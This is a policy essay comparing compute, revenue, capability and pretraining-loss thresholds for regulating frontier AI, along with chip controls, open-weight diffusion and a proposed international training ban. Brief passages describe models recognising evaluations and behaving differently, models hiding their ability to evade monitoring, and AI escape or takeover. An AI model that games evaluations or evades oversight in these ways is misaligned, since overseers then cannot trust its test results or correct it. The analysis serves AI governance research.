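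Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks objected that compliance would cost smaller developers money and could give better-funded laboratories a competitive edge. He also said that 10^25 operations was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models.

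Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. This weakens Sacks's claim that 10^25 is far from the frontier, although some models may well have taken 10^27.

The part about small companies is right about compute. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. But Anthropic's proposal also limits its rules to large developers. If Congress used California's definition, a start-up would be exempt from the rules for large developers, however much compute it used, until its corporate group had more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which is enough to afford to write a risk plan.

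The size test offers less protection to established companies outside the AI industry. A ride-hailing firm or a bank might have billions in revenue and train one model for $14 million. If the test counts all revenue, that model would make the company a large AI developer. Sacks's remark about "most of Silicon Valley" could then come true even if no start-up is affected. Congress could avoid this by counting only AI revenue or AI research spending.

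Companies that sell in Europe already face the EU's threshold of 10^25, which has no revenue test. An American start-up with ten employees that sells there must notify the Commission if its model meets the threshold. A federal rule limited to large developers would add nothing for these companies.

The exemption creates a safety risk that Sacks's objection does not address. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a small company will soon be able to match the leading models of 2026 with 10^25 operations, and the size test would exempt it. Anthropic's proposal would restore supervision of large companies whose better methods had taken them below 10^26 operations, but it would do little about everyone else who learns those methods.

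### What could replace a fixed number

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds have suggested several other tests. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

| Basis of the rule | What regulators measure | When the developer knows the result | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Training compute as a share of the largest run | Before training, if the largest run is public | Do one huge, wasteful run to raise the threshold for everything else |
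| Company size | Revenue, research spending or capital | When the accounts close | Train through a separate company |
| Capability | Test results or an overall index | After at least part of training | Test the model half-heartedly |
| Pretraining loss | Errors in predicting unseen text | By forecast before training, exactly during it | Change the test, or move the effort to reinforcement learning |

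### A line that moves with the frontier

A relative threshold might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. An agency could plan its staffing around that steady workload.

A developer cannot apply the rule without knowing how much compute its competitors have used. Suppose a company plans a run of 5 × 10^25 operations. The rule covers the new model if the largest run so far took 3 × 10^26 operations, but not if it took 6 × 10^26. Outside estimates for some Anthropic models changed by about a factor of four after the December disclosure, so they are not reliable enough for this purpose. The regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish an official threshold, perhaps once a year.

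The bigger problem is that the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose the largest run in 2026 took 3 × 10^26 operations, which puts the threshold at 3 × 10^25, and that a dangerous capability takes 10^26, so the rule covers it. After two years of growth at 4.6-fold a year, the threshold would be about 6 × 10^26. If methods improved tenfold a year, the same capability would then take 10^24, and the threshold would be about 600 times too high to cover it. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would be only ten times too high.

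A relative threshold is therefore suited to finding new dangers, which are likely to appear first in the most advanced models. But it works only if the most advanced models are also the largest, and Anthropic's experience that year suggests they may not be. For a danger that is already known and spreading to other developers, a relative threshold is worse than leaving the existing threshold unchanged.

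### Tests of the company

California's threshold already combines compute with revenue. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the legislature raised the revenue figure while narrowing the bill to answer its opponents. Revenue is easy for outsiders to check, at least at companies with audited accounts, and it doesn't depend on how a developer counts operations.

But a revenue test can be slow to cover a new developer. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that opened in January 2027 with $2 billion from investors would have none to count in 2027. Even if it sold $600 million of services that year, it would not become a large developer until 2028.

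The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several criteria that would cover such a company sooner, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 employees in AI work. Training compute above 10^26 is also listed, and a commission could adjust that figure by regulation. To be covered, the company would also have to develop or control systems with frontier capabilities.

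Research spending is probably a better measure than revenue because it is closer to what the rule is about, but it is easier to manipulate. A company can record an engineer's salary as product development rather than research, or pay a partner outside its corporate group to do the training.

A major advantage of company tests over compute thresholds is that they still cover the largest companies as algorithms improve. If Anthropic's next model took only 10^24 operations to train, it would fall below every threshold for frontier models, but Anthropic would still be one of the largest AI companies. Rules about security or internal research also make more sense for a whole company than for individual models.

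The company tests above are much less effective at covering developers that match an existing model later. If required compute falls tenfold a year, another developer could match a $140 million model for $14 million after one year and $1.4 million after two. None of the tests would cover a developer of that size.

### Tests of the model

Regulators could instead cover any model that can do something dangerous, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Many large developers' safety plans already work this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the industry's safety body, describes how developers name capabilities in advance and use the test results in decisions about development and release.

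One method it covers is a simulated attack. For a biological weapon, testers could give some novices access to the model and others none, then ask both groups to carry out a sequence of core steps in a simulation. The difference in the groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

Such trials need many participants to produce a clear result. Suppose 40 novices work without the model and 4 succeed, while another 40 work with it and 10 succeed. The success rate rises from 10% to 25%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 31 percentage points. That range is consistent with the model making no difference or quadrupling the success rate. A legislature that set the threshold at a 10-point increase could not tell from this trial whether the model exceeded it.

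An overall index such as the ECI takes less work because it uses benchmarks that developers and researchers already run. A threshold set at a certain score would cover every model that reached it, regardless of how much compute its training used. Epoch AI finds that leading models gain about 0.6 units a year on the scale it uses for this estimate, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend is steady, a threshold at GPT-5's level would have been about a year ahead of GPT-4.5.

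The score is a poor measure of specific dangers, though. A model trained only on genetic sequences might be very useful for designing a pathogen and still fail almost every general benchmark. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate, much lower compute threshold for biological models for similar reasons, and a law based on an index would need a separate biological test. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve, and whenever testers switch to harder ones, someone has to decide how the new scores relate to the threshold in the law.

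In both kinds of test, a developer has little reason to give the model good tools or enough time if a high score brings expensive duties. Those choices can affect the result. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a higher token limit changed it from 2 hours to 14. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve. Using an independent tester removes the developer's incentive to get a low score, but the model may still recognise the test.

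The test also comes late. A developer can test unfinished versions during training, but by then it has spent much of the money and the model can be stolen. This is why Heim and Koessler wanted compute to trigger testing. SB 53 likewise favors definitions that a developer can apply before training.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026, for an industry standard rather than a law, falls between a compute threshold and a capability threshold. Companies would agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they reached a stated safety milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

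Loss has an intuitive meaning. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's test corresponds to a probability of about 40%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

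Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, so a model trained to a loss of 0.70 is measured the same way even if its developer used a tenth of the usual operations. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who is unsure that loss is the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. Developers can also forecast loss fairly well from smaller runs and monitor it during training, so a company could stop before crossing a limit.

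It might not have long to prepare. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI after February 2026, a series of models would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in less than seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the rate of 2022 to 2025.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A loss limit just below 0.90 would have treated GPT-4o and o3 the same, although o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

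Developers can also change the number through the way they set up training or format the test. Even honest figures are hard to compare, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, because Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 780. The company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 0.78, while the one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss per token of 0.60 and appears to have passed a limit of 0.70 that its competitor has not reached.

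Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve that problem, but only if the companies used the same test text. Each now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the values. A shared text would have to stay secret, because a developer who trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. A developer trying to stay within a limit would instead look for ways to make its loss seem higher, such as using fewer, longer tokens.

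The remaining drawback Kaplan raises is that companies that reached the limit would have a strong reason to put their effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger. Anthropic also warns, as Lorica reports, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and might then advance much faster than before once the limit was lifted.

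This last objection is serious, but it also applies to a compute threshold that serves as a ban and leaves out any stage of training. Mowshowitz accepts that loss misses "at least half the picture" but still finds it useful, even if regulators can at first compare only models from the same company. He seems right about monitoring, but a binding limit would need the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions, and the companies have not yet agreed on what those should be.

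Kaplan suggests tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan's measures relate more directly to the danger than compute or loss does, but they have the weaknesses of any capability test. The ability to evade monitoring is especially hard to measure, since a model that is good at it may also be good at hiding it from the tester.

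### "And" or "or"

Most proposals combine several tests because each one misses something, and their effect depends heavily on how the law joins the tests. California's heaviest duties apply only if a model took more than 10^26 operations to train and its developer has more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's proposal has the same structure with a lower compute figure. Under such a rule, a model below the compute threshold is exempt however large its developer is, so the rule weakens as the compute needed to train a capable model falls.

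If the law applied to developers that met either the compute test or the company test, a large company's models would remain covered however efficient its methods became, and a small company would be covered once it trained a very large model. Start-ups would object to this more strongly than to anything in Anthropic's draft. The EU comes closer to such a rule, because the Commission can designate a capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A small developer with an efficient and dangerous model would still meet neither test, so the regulator would need some way to learn that the model exists.

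## How long control over compute can restrain a capability

Chip records can help a regulator learn about a small developer's model, but only while the model needs more chips than someone can gather unnoticed. Goodman and colleagues' two bounds for computer exports expressed the same condition. Control over a capability lasts as long as it requires more computing power than a determined buyer can get despite the controls.

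### Working out the time available

Suppose a capability requires K times as much compute as some group can gather unobserved. Better methods divide the required compute by g each year, while the group's hidden hardware grows by a factor of h. The group catches up when (g × h)^t equals K, so the time in years is

t = ln K ÷ ln(g × h)

A group that hid 1,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and ran them for 90 days would get about 3 × 10^24 operations. If the capability takes 10^26 operations today, K is about 32. With a constant number of chips (h = 1), the gap closes in 3.2 years at g = 3, 1.9 years at g = 6 and 0.85 years at g = 60. The table adds a smaller and a larger group.

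| Hidden chips | Operations in 90 days | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 | Years at g = 10 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10^22 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Better enforcement adds limited time because the delay grows only with the logarithm of K. If police found 900 of the 1,000 chips, K would rise tenfold, but at g = 6 this would delay the group by only about 15 more months. If the group instead doubled its hidden hardware every year, the delay would fall from 1.9 years to 1.4.

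Control over compute fails first against a state with 10,000 chips in a secret data centre and last against a small group. This is fortunate because a state could lose trade and territory if its rivals found out, while a terrorist group may not care whether it is discovered.

The required compute is the least certain input. Nobody has measured how many operations a dangerous capability takes, and if the answer is 10^24 rather than 10^26, the group with 1,000 chips could start training today. The amount of hidden hardware is nearly as uncertain. Barnett expects smuggling and stockpiling by governments that foresee a ban to add to it, but gives no total. The rate g is also uncertain for a small group, which might progress more slowly because some improvements help only at large scale, or faster because it could train on a stronger model's outputs.

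### Why a temporary lead is still useful

A control that lasts two or three years can be worth having if someone uses the time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They measure efficiency as performance per dollar, so it reflects both cheaper chips and better methods. They report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

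Such a fall in cost lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives everyone more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The companies that already spend the most also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to reach each new capability first, even while older capabilities spread.

The timing formula also gives the length of their lead. If a company uses 100 times as much compute as a follower, K is 100 for any capability the company has only just reached. At g = 10, the follower needs two years to match it. By then, the company can do with the same compute what would have taken 100 times as much two years earlier, so it has reached more advanced capabilities. Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their best methods secret, which lengthens the lead.

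During that time, the leading companies can test their models for dangerous abilities and warn governments. They can also use the stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues doubt that companies will always do this on their own, so governments may have to pay for it.

This argument depends on defence being feasible. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A lead also matters little once extra performance stops being useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and small developers could then catch up with the leaders. If the help a novice needs to make a pathogen has a similar ceiling, small developers' models could reach it too, and defenders' better models may not make up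 for that.

The largest companies may not even be the first to develop a capability in every field. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth as many as GPT-3, a model from about the same time. Sixteen of the chips in the illustration could perform that many in under five hours. No realistic control over compute would restrain a dangerous model that took so few operations to train.

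### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, argues that limits on chips can work when a rule targets the frontier, because the most advanced models at any given time take large and growing amounts of compute. She argues that such limits cannot work over many years when a rule targets a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, because a model with that capability becomes cheaper to train every year.

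Toner illustrates this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

The alternative is to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Toner suggests using it, for example, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power and water companies improve their computer security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise urges governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, because development becomes harder to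 control as the number of developers grows.

Control over compute can still serve this strategy by lengthening the buffer. Toner supports limited delays of that kind and also better forecasting, which starts the buffer earlier. If tests in January show that a capability will probably arrive in June, and it becomes widely available six months later, defenders have 11 months to prepare instead of six.

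Toner does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough, and expects trouble if several new dangers arrive within a few years. The argument covers only misuse by people. Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### How long the buffer has been in practice

The buffer is shortest when a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. A user then needs only enough chips to run it, and training compute no longer matters in the formula because the developer has already trained the model.

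In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index (ECI), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch's data also shows that a follower may need much less compute than the developer it follows. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0. Epoch's estimate of its training compute, 6.6 × 10^25 operations, is speculative and could be far off. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights. It scored 148.2, close enough for the margins of error to overlap. Its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is about one-eleventh of the GPT-5 estimate and below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

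The lag is similar for hacking, one of the main worries about misuse. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in AISI's cyber tests. It roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of a later version, GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months.

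Published estimates may somewhat understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But even ten months is much less than the two or three years estimated from the formula for a group that must train its own model.

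These results support Pilz and colleagues' claim about who reaches a capability first. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen came in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and they prompted international warnings. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, defenders had until between August and November to prepare for a model of that strength that anyone could download. That is enough time to fix known flaws in widely used software but not to rebuild the security of a country's power and water companies, so Toner's strategy depends on defenders starting before the frontier models arrive.

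Compute still limits what someone can do with a downloaded model. A person with a few chips can run one or two copies, while a large company can run thousands to look for flaws or detect attacks. Control over chips could therefore reduce the scale of misuse even after it no longer prevents access to the model.

Control over compute could also prevent some releases, because the developers of the best open-weight models use large clusters. A government could require them to test a model before publishing its parameters. But many of these developers are Chinese, so an American or European threshold would not cover them unless China agreed to a similar one.

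### A proposal to ban large training runs

The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades.

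| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 | Banned |
| Other training | Above 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Someone could therefore break the ban outside the monitored facilities, but only very slowly, unless they could link several such clusters.

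Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows where danger begins and they wanted a margin for better methods. That is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. They set a lower limit on further training because 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are available to download, so an agreement can't stop people from running them, but it can restrict large modifications.

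The plan also avoids the slow legislative process that makes California's threshold hard to adjust. The head of the coalition's technical body could change any of these limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Inspectors would also see models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and an unexpected improvement in those models would be a sign that the limits were too high.

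### Why the proposal restricts research

Limits on chips would not hold for decades if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute required for a given capability fell threefold each year, the lowest of the common estimates, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would have to fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. If required compute fell tenfold a year, the limit would be below two after the first year. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

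Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut required compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. In the illustration with 1,000 hidden chips, one such discovery would shorten the 3.2 years at g = 3 to about 1.4 years.

If inspectors find every cluster larger than 16 chips, K is about 2,000 for a capability that takes 10^26 operations. For control to last 20 years, research would have to slow enough to keep g below 1.5, even if hidden hardware did not grow. No published estimate of the present rate has a central value that low.

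The agreement would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training across many small sites or otherwise avoid the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A coalition body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Developers could use only methods on an approved list in training runs above 10^22 operations.

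Barnett reaches a similar view while asking how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. *The Closing Window* rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, but the spread of untracked chips only difficult. That seems right, because a government can find and seize chips but cannot make researchers forget a method they have read about. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

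For now, Barnett recommends only smaller steps that keep those limits possible later, such as tracking chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. These steps raise K or stop it from falling, but they do not change g. At g = 6, each year of delay divides K by six, so governments that wait for clear evidence of danger may have little time left to restrain the capability once they have that evidence.

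### Whether chip limits would slow research by themselves

Governments might hope that limiting access to chips would slow research without restricting it directly, since researchers need chips for their experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea by examining 36 pre-training improvements used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

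About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The share would also have been about half under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Nine took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be confirmed without a full training run.

The transformer was one of the largest efficiency improvements, and it came from a very small experiment. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations for all the experiments in their paper, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at 40% of its rated speed could perform that many in 28 hours. Gundlach and colleagues attributed much of the total efficiency gain since then to this design.

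Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably do not slow it much in rival countries. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let a researcher own 16 H100s without monitoring, twice the cap in this test. Its hardware limits would therefore leave much of this research possible, so the agreement would have to rely on the legal ban.

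Kaplan's statement that compute may be the most important resource in AI research seems to contradict Barnett's findings. They differ partly because Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests of whether a method still helps at large scale. Someone with eight chips could have run the transformer experiments, but might not have known which of a hundred ideas to try. The study also left out post-training and everything that companies keep secret.

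Research is also requiring more compute. Among improvements that took a significant number of operations to develop, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median improvement will take around 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap below that level might slow progress. But a cap would also change what researchers work on. Barnett suggests that scarce compute could push them towards methods that help small models, which a compute threshold misses.

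### The cost to other research

A ban on making general-purpose AI more efficient would also affect people with no interest in superintelligence. Universities want training to take less compute because they have few chips, and more efficient chips use less electricity. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would exempt work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars.

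The exemption would be hard to apply, because nobody can tell in advance how widely useful a method will be. The inventors of the transformer first presented it as a way to translate between languages. An official in 2017 might reasonably have exempted it as a particular application.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects more broadly to the burden of restricting AI research. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a weapon needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A government that restricted AI research would take on a comparable burden without an equivalent material to count.

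How much sacrifice is acceptable depends mainly on the danger. Scher and colleagues want to prevent an AI takeover that nobody could recover from, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Toner is writing about hackers and terrorists, whose attacks a society can prepare for and usually recover from. She does not offer adaptation as an answer to takeover, so the two positions are closer than they look. For misuse alone, a ban on research seems to sacrifice far too much for the delay it would bring.

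### Inspecting chips and researchers

Any such agreement would need inspections that governments trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think verification is probably feasible with enough political will, but most of the methods they examine need years of development. Inspectors could begin almost at once with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training a model requires passing much more data between groups than running one does, so slow connections would obstruct training but still allow models to run.

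Better ways to train across distant sites would weaken both the counting and the connection limits. A government that wanted to cheat could split a large run among sites with a few thousand chips each, or perhaps fewer, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. For the same reason, they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings.

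A meter inside each chip would make inspection less intrusive. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years. At g = 3, required compute would fall about 420-fold in five and a half years. In the illustration, the group with 1,000 hidden chips catches up after 3.2 years, long before most chips would have meters.

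Research is harder to inspect than chips because it may leave no physical trace. Scher and colleagues suggest holding interviews, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring where former AI researchers work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so a secret programme that recruited many of the best might attract attention. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments may not open classified programmes to their rivals.

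Union Carbide estimated that centrifuge secrecy delayed a country by only two or three years, which is a discouraging precedent. AI methods are already in textbooks and free software, and far more people understand them than ever had access to centrifuge research.

### AI systems that do the research

Restrictions on researchers also depend on research needing people. Barnett expects these restrictions to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research, because a developer could then improve its methods with a data centre and very few staff. It could do so without researchers having to move abroad or answer inspectors' questions.

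The proposed agreement is exposed to this because it lets people keep running existing models, so that the public keeps the services it already uses. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that those models were not obviously capable of advancing the field much. That judgement is over a year old, and Kaplan wants companies to track how much AI speeds up AI research. If models can do a large share of that research, inspectors would have to examine what people ask the models to do, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a data centre is training a model.

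An agreement that began before such models existed could prevent anyone from training them, but a later one would have to restrict their use. In that case, g could rise just when the agreement was meant to lower it.

### Copying a finished model

A trained model is also much easier to hide than the chips that produced it. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. During training, companies make many copies of the model, spread over many chips, and save earlier versions. This is partly why Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

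The IAEA looks for missing nuclear material by comparing what should be in a plant with what is there. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, inspectors may notice the shortfall. This method has no equivalent for a model file, because copying the file leaves the original in place and the owner's records unchanged.

Someone with a copy of a model can also improve it through further training. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would reach the proposed limit of 10^23 operations on further training in about six months, and 1,000 would reach it in about three days. Those times don't depend on how much compute the original developer used. A threshold could have stopped a developer from training a dangerous model with 10^26 operations, but once a copy is outside the developer's control, a small group needs only enough chips to run it and do any further training it wants.
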